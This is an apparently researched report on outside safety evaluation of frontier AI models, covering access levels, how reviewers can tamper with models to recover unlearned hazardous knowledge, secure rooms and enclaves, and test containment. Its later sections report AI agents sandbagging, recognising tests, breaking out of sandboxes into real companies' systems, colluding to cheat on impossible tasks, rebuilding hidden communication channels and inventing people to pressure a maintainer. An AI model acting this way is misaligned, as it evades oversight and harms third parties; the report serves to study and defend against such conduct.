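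Information also saves time. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model well requires code and settings that may take weeks or months of testing to get right. A reviewer who gets the developer's settings can start on the actual question instead of working them out from nothing, which may use up the whole review and still produce a weak result.

### When prompts miss what training recovers

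Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and ran no new experiment. In one of their examples, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by computing them with full access to an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor limited to ordinary prompting would probably have missed these attacks, which looked like gibberish to a human reader.

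*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit, on the grounds that the outputs reflect how the system would behave in practice, the method works whatever is inside the model, and it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. These are good reasons to use it to study how a product treats its customers, but they are weaker for studying what a thief could do with the model's weights, because the thief can change the model.

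Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much a reviewer can miss by working only with inputs. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and applied eight methods meant to make it "unlearn" hazardous biology. They attacked 65 models in total, made up of versions saved at different stages and one public model.

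They then tried to get the knowledge back with 11 techniques. Five changed only the input, and six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The score was the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing earns about 25%. Results for the original model and four of the methods were as follows:

| Model | Before attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
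|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting scored best overall at removing the knowledge while leaving the rest of the model intact. A black-box reviewer would have seen 28% at most and might well have reported that the knowledge was gone, but tampering brought back nearly all of it. Only tamper attack resistance withstood tampering, and it had damaged the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

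Fine-tuning on biology papers probably uncovers knowledge the model still had, rather than teaching it the answers. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A model that had lost the knowledge would be unlikely to relearn that much biology from so little text.

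The experiment also matters for models that nobody outside the company can fine-tune. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied attacks that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A reviewer can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might bring out. However, all of these models came from one small model, and choosing the right answer on a test is much easier than carrying out an attack, so the exact figures may not transfer to the largest systems.

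OpenAI did a similar study at full strength before it released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, in August 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can fine-tune it, so testing only the released version would have revealed little about the risk. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser, then trained it by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards successful attempts. For hacking, they trained it in a coding environment on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

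The altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger threshold in the company's safety framework. gpt-oss might be marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model.

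This is a good example of a quarantined study because OpenAI published the conclusion but kept the altered models to itself. The negative result is fairly strong because OpenAI used its own training tools, which few attackers could match. But OpenAI was judging the risk of a model it wanted to release. Outsiders cannot examine the altered models, although they can download gpt-oss and try to train a more dangerous version themselves. They cannot do this with a closed model, so it matters even more that an outside reviewer is allowed to fine-tune it.

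### Models that recognise a test

O'Brien also writes, in *Evaluation Awareness*, that advanced models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. Some then underperform on capability tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or act safer than they are.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, a company that tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI. Researchers edited o3's written reasoning while the model worked through a task. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning as well as reading it.

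Reviewers who read only a model's written reasoning also miss cases of test awareness. Anthropic studied Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that turns activations into text, and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being tested at a rate of 0.8%. With a related technique, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time where the model had written nothing about being tested. These tools are new and can be wrong, so the percentages are rough.

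These figures show that a model's apparent view of its situation can change a test result, and that its written reasoning reveals that view only partly. This is a good argument for letting reviewers see activations. The figures are weaker evidence that any particular model scored low on purpose, because none of them measures a hidden dangerous capability. The o3 experiment was about misconduct, and a model can notice a test without holding back any skill.

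Apollo goes further and asks evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. That seems too strong for a simple knowledge test, where a model must know the answer to do well, but the assumption is a sensible precaution when a low score is the main reason for calling a model safe. Fine-tuning also helps in that case, because rewarding a model for succeeding at a task makes it harder for the model to keep failing.

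### Time

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5.

In three weeks or less, reviewers can run existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues say they usually cannot design new tests, build scaffolding for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. Short access also weakens the evidence from failed attempts, as the 3/n rule shows. Suppose the developer's interface allows 20 long attempts a day. If all 100 attempts over five days fail, the success rate could still be 3%. If all 400 attempts over twenty days fail, the bound falls to 0.75%. Both figures assume that the reviewer starts testing on the first day and loses no time to bugs.

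Access had not improved by July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said the problem arose because the arrangement was voluntary, so evaluators had to keep the company's goodwill.

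Reviewers with deeper access can also have little time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that they had six days. The Code's figure is for evaluations, so it is only a loose comparison for an incident investigation.

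Developers have reasons to keep reviews short, since a long review needs staff to supervise it and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that reviewers end up testing something other than the product. Better access can make up for some of the lost time, since token probabilities reduce the number of samples a reviewer needs. But extra time does not replace access, because a *backdoor* (hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger) is very hard to find from outside however long the reviewer looks.

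### Why the final version may be too late

Most outside testing is done on finished or nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that this can miss *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and its reasoning is too obscure to interpret. A model might meet only one of these conditions halfway through training and both at the end. Warning signs would then be visible in the earlier version but not in the one reviewers receive.

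Apollo proposes three kinds of access to a training run. Evaluators could test *checkpoints*, the versions of the model that a developer saves during training. They could inspect the data and reward signals to see whether training encouraged the bad behaviour. They could also review the developer's decisions, because a developer who sees alarming reasoning and trains the model on nicer-looking examples may remove the sign of a problem without fixing it. Each such response can be reasonable by itself, but Apollo worries about the combined effect of many of them.

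Apollo acknowledges that nobody has seen such a schemer emerge outside an experiment, and that scheming might be no easier to detect in the middle of training than at the end. Apollo also intends to offer these assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard. AISI reached a similar but milder conclusion from its own testing. It recommends tests at intervals across a model's life, including during training when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks.

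Apollo Research argued on 29 September 2026 that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. It concluded that meaningful outside testing needs embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. OpenAI has confirmed that the model behind the attack was an internal research model that it never meant to release. That model would therefore never have had a pre-release test.

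Apollo's July proposal covers the training that leads up to a release, so an evaluator with that mandate might never have seen the research model either. To cover such cases, an access agreement has to include models that the company builds only for its own use.

### Cost, staff time and theft

Developers can reply that they already do this work and do it better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply. Apollo concedes much of this, and doubts that outsiders would save a developer money by finding ordinary training faults. It argues for outside assessment because developers have little commercial reason to look for some problems, and because outsiders have no reason to trust a company's account of its own model.

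Staff time is a constraint, because someone has to set up the access, monitor it and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may not have people with the right experience to spare. They suggest common standards to shorten negotiations and one staff member to coordinate each review. Delay is less of a problem for training-run assessments than for tests of a final version, because evaluators can work while training continues.

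Theft is the most serious objection, and how serious it is depends on what the reviewer sees. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk from information that fits into a few sentences. A developer can protect bulk information, such as training data and large collections of a model's reasoning, by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. But no technical control can take back something short, such as an algorithmic trick, once an evaluator has understood it, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

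Casper and colleagues answer that employees carry the same knowledge, and that AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. An auditor under contract may be less of a risk than an engineer whom rivals are trying to hire. This is a fair reply about trade secrets, but it is less reassuring about model weights, because a developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, since a model trained on them will get a misleading score. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, also look for safeguards that protect both evaluator and developer.

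The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give a reviewer a copy of the weights, but few of the methods in this section require one. Casper and colleagues describe *de facto white-box* access, in which the reviewer can run any analysis on the model's internals but cannot copy its parameters. A developer could provide this through a special interface, or perhaps eventually through a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The risk of theft is an even weaker reason to refuse a longer review, because a reviewer who has already used an interface for a week learns few new secrets in the next three weeks. A developer who refuses the extra time is therefore mostly protecting its release date.

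## How the seal is kept: rooms, interfaces, enclaves and contracts

If a developer gives a reviewer an interface instead of a copy of the model, that removes the simplest way of stealing the weights. But a reviewer might still carry a hazardous answer out in a notebook, a thief might steal the reviewer's password, or an account might stay open after the review ends. Hurel and colleagues sorted these threats into seven categories in May 2026, after three online workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts, some from leading AI companies.

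### Seven risks of letting someone in

| Risk | What happens | Nearest known case |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Somebody gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by *distillation*, which means training another model on the first one's answers | OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
| Capability reconstruction | Somebody learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one | A US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about its AI data centres |
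| Model manipulation | Somebody alters the model, for example by planting hidden behaviour in it | The maker of WormGPT, a tool for criminals, claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on data about malicious software |
| Jailbreak | Somebody gets past the safeguards without changing the model | Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an outsider's email extract private data |
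| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | The weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses a reviewer's login | Attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier in 2025 and took large amounts of its customers' data |
| Access persistence | A reviewer's access outlasts the review, and somebody exploits it | A contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to anyone |

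Hurel and colleagues treat *weaponisation*, the use of a model's capabilities to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other seven.

Hardly any of these cases involved a safety review. LLaMA comes closest, because Meta had sent the model to approved researchers. The DeepSeek and Google cases are accusations. WormGPT is weak evidence about reviewers, since its maker started from a model anyone could download. Hurel and colleagues cite demonstrations by researchers, but no actual incident, to support the idea that an evaluator might plant hidden behaviour in a closed model. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies publish too little about incidents for outsiders to tell which ones.

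They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. In the table below, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and a dash means they gave no rating.

| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Internals, reading | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
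| Internals, changing | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Settings | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Test data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing hardware | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

"High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without this access. The rating doesn't measure how likely the attack is, so an attack nobody has ever tried can be rated high.

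Reading a model's internals is rated high for theft risk because a reviewer who can read the weights may be able to copy them. Asking the model questions is rated medium, since a thief could, over time, collect enough answers to distill it. Test data and results carry little risk overall but are rated high for accidental exposure. A sealed review of a dangerous capability produces a report on the model's weaknesses, which would give an attacker a list of things to try if it leaked.

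The paper calls its ratings indicative, and at least one cell looks wrong. "Tools and connections" includes login credentials, and the paper elsewhere names credential compromise as a risk of this access, but the matrix has no rating for it. The list of seven risks also reflects the developer's perspective. It omits the risk that the developer sees the evaluator's test questions, although Bucknall and colleagues had complained a year earlier that many proposals for secure access overlooked this. One such proposal required the model's owner to read and approve all of the auditor's code.

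*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk of leaks, but the evaluator still has to trust that nobody at the company makes a mistake.

### A session from start to finish

For each risk Hurel and colleagues list technical, procedural and contractual controls. A session that used most of them would go roughly like this:

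1. The developer confirms who the reviewer is, after whatever vetting the programme requires, and checks the security of the reviewer's organisation. Both sides sign terms on confidentiality, the destruction of data and the reporting of leaks.
2. The reviewer receives an account that opens only what the agreed test needs and expires on a fixed date. Logging in takes a physical security key as well as a password, so a stolen password is not enough.
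3. The reviewer works through a remote interface or in a secure room, on a system that does not allow free export of files.
4. The system logs the session, and staff look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of systematic questions that would suit distillation.
5. Somebody checks whatever is due to leave. A table of scores is usually harmless, while a transcript with hazardous answers stays inside or goes to secure storage.
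6. The account closes by itself at the end. Both sides then work through a checklist to find forgotten accounts and leftover copies.

A log read a week later helps an investigation but can't stop the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute switched to real-time monitoring after AI agents in one of its tests went beyond their task.

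Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. This is practical because the developer runs the machines, but the developer then also holds the log, and a complete log contains every question the evaluator asked. Steps 4 and 5 therefore protect the developer but disadvantage the evaluator, unless the two agree on who may read what.

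Contractual terms cover conduct that software cannot control. They can forbid reviewers to record answers in bulk for distillation or to use what they learned for a competitor. They can also require reviewers to tell the developer about a newly found dangerous capability within a set number of hours, and protect those who act in good faith from lawsuits. A contract still binds reviewers after they leave with what they have learned, but it won't stop a spy or thief who never signed it.

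### Interfaces, reading rooms and secure facilities

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, argue for using secure physical rooms. They say that audits are shallow when auditors can only ask questions, but that giving auditors the weights risks a leak. They propose borrowing from intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry, where people work on secret material in special facilities. Visitors hand in their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, the guards are armed, and staff regularly search for hidden devices. These controls limit what auditors can take out, so they can be given full access inside.

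Volkov and colleagues call the same thing a "secure reading room". A company can also set up a simpler room on its own premises, with a supervisor, a company computer and no shielding. As a softer measure, Volkov and colleagues propose a locked-down laptop that has no usable ports and does little more than check the user's identity and connect to the company's research system. The user has only a screen and a keyboard, so data can leave only as fast as a person can copy it.

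| Setting | Copying the weights in bulk | Photographs and notes | Use of a stolen password | Hidden transmitters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Stops it if the interface never releases weights and limits the flow of data | No protection | Some protection, with a physical key | No protection | No protection |
| Locked-down laptop | Makes it very slow | No protection | The thief also needs the laptop | No protection | No protection |
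| Reading room on site | Stops it if the computer has no way out | Stops them if staff take phones and paper | The thief also has to get past the door | Little protection | No protection |
| Secure facility | Stops it | Stops them | The thief also has to get past the guards | Strong protection | No protection |

De facto white-box access lets a reviewer experiment on a model's internals without getting a copy of the weights, so the dilemma is less severe than Volkov and colleagues suggested. A secure room still helps when the model's answers are hazardous, because a remote reviewer can photograph the screen without anyone knowing.

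The room's cost is unclear. Volkov and colleagues believed that shared facilities in universities and AI centres could easily pay for themselves, but they left the calculation for later. They also didn't know whether working in one would slow an auditor down by 20% or by a factor of ten. If a reviewer has only one week with a model, a tenfold slowdown would ruin the review. It seems reasonable to reserve the facility for the most hazardous transcripts and direct work on the weights, and to use an interface for everything else.

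### What a limit on data can protect

A developer can cap the amount of data that leaves its system each day. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters of one byte each, so its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy them all out. During a 20-day review, the thief could get only 2% of the weights, which isn't enough to run the model.

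The time needed to steal the weights equals their size divided by the cap. If the thief can compress each parameter to half a byte, the time falls from 1,000 days to 500. If instead ten reviewers each have their own allowance and work together, it falls to 100 days, so the cap has to apply to all accounts combined. A small model of 8 billion parameters would take only 8 days to steal.

Caps on data flow protect the weights but do almost nothing to contain hazardous knowledge. A page of hazardous instructions takes up about 3 kilobytes, so more than 300,000 pages could leave each day under the 1-gigabyte cap. If the developer cut the cap to 1 megabyte a day, stealing the weights would take about 2,700 years, but more than 300 pages could still leave every day. A recipe would fit under any cap that leaves room for a reviewer's report, and a person can memorise the important part of a recipe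 anyway.

They are also a poor defence against distillation. Someone who collects 300,000 pages of answers a day soon has a lot of training material, so the developer needs a separate limit on questions and a person to check what the questions are for.

A tight cap may be hardest on the reviewers doing the most useful work. A hypothetical model of plausible size might have 100 layers and compute 16,000 numbers per layer for every token, at two bytes each. Its activations would come to 3.2 megabytes per token, or 3.2 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, which is three times the daily allowance. A reviewer who wants to study activations therefore has to run the analysis on the developer's machines and take out only the result. This is technically workable, but it again lets the developer watch the test.

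### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

The developer has the weights, the evaluator has the questions, and the test needs both on the same machine. Whoever owns an ordinary machine can see everything on it. A secure enclave is meant to let the two sides use a machine that neither of them can look into. Trask and colleagues describe how this works:

1. The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signature.
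2. One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. The chip makes a fresh key, encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. Somebody who pulled out the memory would find only encrypted data.
3. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware up to the testing program, the machine computes its hash. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed statement is the *hardware attestation*.
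4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If the source code is public, a party can build the software itself and see whether it gets the same hashes. The party also supplies a random number that the statement must contain, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
5. The statement includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. With it, the developer and the evaluator set up encrypted connections that end inside this particular enclave, and send in the weights and the questions.
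6. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs it, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The party that rents the machine can switch it off, but has no other advantage.

The approval in the last step is difficult because each side has to be sure that the other's code won't smuggle anything out, but the code itself may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of those functions can send data anywhere. The evaluator learns that the model can't send the questions back to its owner, but not how the model works.

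Even a perfect enclave can't ensure that a test is well designed, because the attestation only identifies the program. The recipients also have to choose the "agreed result" carefully. A single score reveals very little, but if the result is the model's full answers, as an evaluator will often want, hazardous knowledge leaves the enclave just as it would leave an ordinary interface.

A harder conflict arises when neither side can see the other's material. By design, the developer can't see what the evaluator asks, which rules out the live monitoring and query review used in the session above. This hardly matters for an ordinary test of a public product, but it matters a lot for a helpful-only model with dangerous skills, because a malicious evaluator could extract an attack plan unobserved. One possible compromise is to release only scores by default and keep an encrypted log that can be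 opened only if both parties agree or a court does.

The guarantees also depend on the hardware. Trask and colleagues note that they hold only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not work together against the user. Researchers have found flaws in enclaves before, and attestation helps somewhat because it lets a user refuse any machine with out-of-date firmware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that a sceptic can choose which signature to trust. But each additional enclave holds another copy of the secrets, and one broken enclave is enough to leak them. The approach therefore suits someone who cares more about a believable result than about protecting the weights.

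### The pilots, and what they cost

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. The machines took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the test and deliver the result, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

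*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) overstates the trial's success when it presents the biology questions as private to the institute and the weights as private to Anthropic. GPT-2, by then an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's real one, and the test data was five rows from a public set of biology questions, so neither side had a secret to protect. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which no company would accept for a current model. The trial did show that a government body and a company could agree on a joint computation and carry it out.

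Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge measured costs more carefully. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud and tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave could use only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models.

| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general knowledge test |
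|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, same machine with all 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one. Most of the extra cost came from having to rent a bigger machine and leave half of it to the host. Encryption added little, since the enclave was only about 10% slower. At Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times that they give is for ordinary processors outside an enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a hacking attempt that takes a million tokens would last more than six days, which is too slow for testing a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps 5 times with GPUs that support enclaves.

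In their design, the enclave also publishes the result in a public log, together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that it is the one the auditors tested. This would settle whether the company tested one version and released another, a question that contracts handle badly.

The 2026 pilot was the first with real secrets on both sides. Trask and colleagues loaded Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, into an enclave with a GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI, an American institute for AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own private prompts on harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation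 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, a figure they take from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. They do not report a measurement of their own. The figure may well be right for the encryption alone, but it does not cover staff time, and the researchers name legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle.

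The protection was also weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in their summary implies. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and replacing it with open code would have been too much work for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confine it to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hashes. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and used its own services to sign and check the attestation, so even an evaluator who didn't trust Google had to rely on it at several points. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and leave the improvements for later, and the pilot is still a real advance on the stand-ins of 2024.

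Enclaves also have to work at a larger scale. The GPU in the pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory, and the terabyte of weights in the earlier example would need at least 13 of them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that in larger clusters, the timing of messages between chips may reveal facts about the model. None of the three projects fine-tuned a model or gave it tools, which are the things a reviewer of dangerous capabilities most needs to do. For now, an enclave is a good way to ask a closed model secret questions, but a developer who wants a full study of hacking ability still needs an interface or a room.

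### Zero-knowledge proofs

People who rely on an enclave have to trust a chip. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for that trust by showing mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer could publish a hash of its model's weights and later prove that a particular answer came from the model with that hash. An auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights, and would know that the developer had not substituted a safer model.

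Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. If the slowdown were a factor of 1,000, a test that normally takes an hour would take about six weeks. The approach also doesn't hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to make the proof. Its best use at present is probably a spot check, in which the auditor asks for a proof of a few answers chosen at random from a large test.

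### Two leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a language model for researchers, in February 2023 and sent it to people it had approved. About a week after the announcement, anyone could download the full weights from the internet. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure, and blame human and technical errors together with inadequate protection. That describes Meta's side of it, but whoever posted the files presumably did so on purpose. Some people suspected that Meta had wanted the leak, although that is speculation.

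Meta had checked who the researchers were, which is step 1 of the session above and nearly the only step that could have helped. Expiring accounts, session logs, closing checklists and caps on data flow don't help once the developer has sent the reviewer the file. An interface or a reading room would have prevented this leak.

The French company Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024. It had shared a model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the person who posted the model add an attribution, which shows how little a developer can do after a leak. Volkov and colleagues use both cases to argue for secure rooms, though they note that Mistral's partners were developing applications, not auditing. This difference matters little for the security of the weights, because a copy is equally easy to leak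 whatever its holder wanted it for.

In April 2026 people without authorisation reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview. Unauthorised use is less final than a leaked file as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off the intruders and good logs will show what they asked for. But the interface only limits the damage, since the developer can't take back an exploit that the model has already written for an intruder.

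Each organisation given access also adds ways for an intruder or insider to misuse the model. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year that somebody misuses one of its logins. With 50 organisations, about as many as Project Glasswing had at its start, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 39%. The 1% is invented and the organisations' risks are not independent, but the overall risk does rise with the number of organisations. Physical keys, a separate account for every person, short expiry dates and live monitoring reduce the risk per organisation. These measures deserve more attention than elaborate protection of the weights when the danger lies in what the model will do for anyone who is logged in.

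## Keeping the model itself contained during a study

Containment restricts the model itself, whereas sealing restricts people and information. Containment matters most for an *agent*, a model with tools that works through many steps on its own. A model that only answers questions about pathogens can do little until somebody acts on the answers, so sealing covers most of the risk. An agent that can run code and reach a network can damage other people's computers even if nobody in the study leaks anything. Testers therefore put it in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside.

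Sealing and containment can fail separately. LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, but the model did nothing by itself. In 2026, agents under test broke into the systems of companies unconnected to the tests, even though the agents' weights stayed where they were.

### Three conditions that press reports merge

Reports of these incidents often say that a model "escaped". That word covers three different conditions of the test environment:

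- **Failed isolation:** the environment was closed, and the model found a way out.
- **Misconfiguration:** the testers believed the environment was closed, but it was open from the start.
- **Deliberate connection:** the testers gave the model internet access on purpose, and it used that access for things they had not intended.

For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* describes models that "escaped their test environments", although by Anthropic's account they used a connection that somebody had left open. Each condition needs a different remedy. A stronger sandbox helps against failed isolation, and a check before every run helps against misconfiguration. A deliberate connection needs limits on what the model may do with it and somebody watching. Knowing which of the three conditions applied doesn't establish whether the model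 behaved acceptably once it could reach the outside.

### The cases of 2026

The table sorts the best-documented cases. It draws on CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Case | Date | Condition | Scale | Known harm |
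|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July; OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July | Failed isolation | About 17,600 recorded actions | Break-in to Hugging Face's live systems and theft of test answers; four accounts on other services affected |
| Anthropic's models at the contractor Irregular | From April; Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Misconfiguration | 6 of 141,006 runs | Break-ins at three organisations; access to several hundred rows of live data; harmful software ran on 15 systems |
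| An OpenAI model at Irregular | 2026 | Misconfiguration | One website | Break-in to a real site that shared its name with a fictional target |
| AISI's cyber test | 25 to 28 July | Deliberate connection | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found |

Meta and Google have also disclosed cases, though with fewer details than Anthropic. Irregular has said that its customers' public disclosures trace to one fault in a single test scenario. If that statement covers the Meta and Google cases at Irregular, they also belong under misconfiguration. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga dates a breach by Google's Gemini to May and complains that Google took about four months to confirm it. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised action in training or testing at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta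 between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the true number above 80, but that figure is his own tally.

Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to start a review on 23 July. It had identified all three by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed anything. In the worst sequence of the AISI test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour, but AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

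Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's was ten in 122, or about one in 12. The two rates measure different things, so the roughly 2,000-fold gap doesn't show how much more dangerous a deliberate connection is. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI counted any distinct action beyond the scope of the test. AISI's runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Nine of AISI's ten runs were among 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

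Many of these agents had a task they could not complete as intended, which is a better clue to the cause. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model could not reach its fictional target and searched elsewhere. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face case cited by CSIS, models in training accidentally received impossible tasks weeks before the attack and worked together to cheat. OpenAI patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. Impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior, since some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

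### Was it the box or the model?

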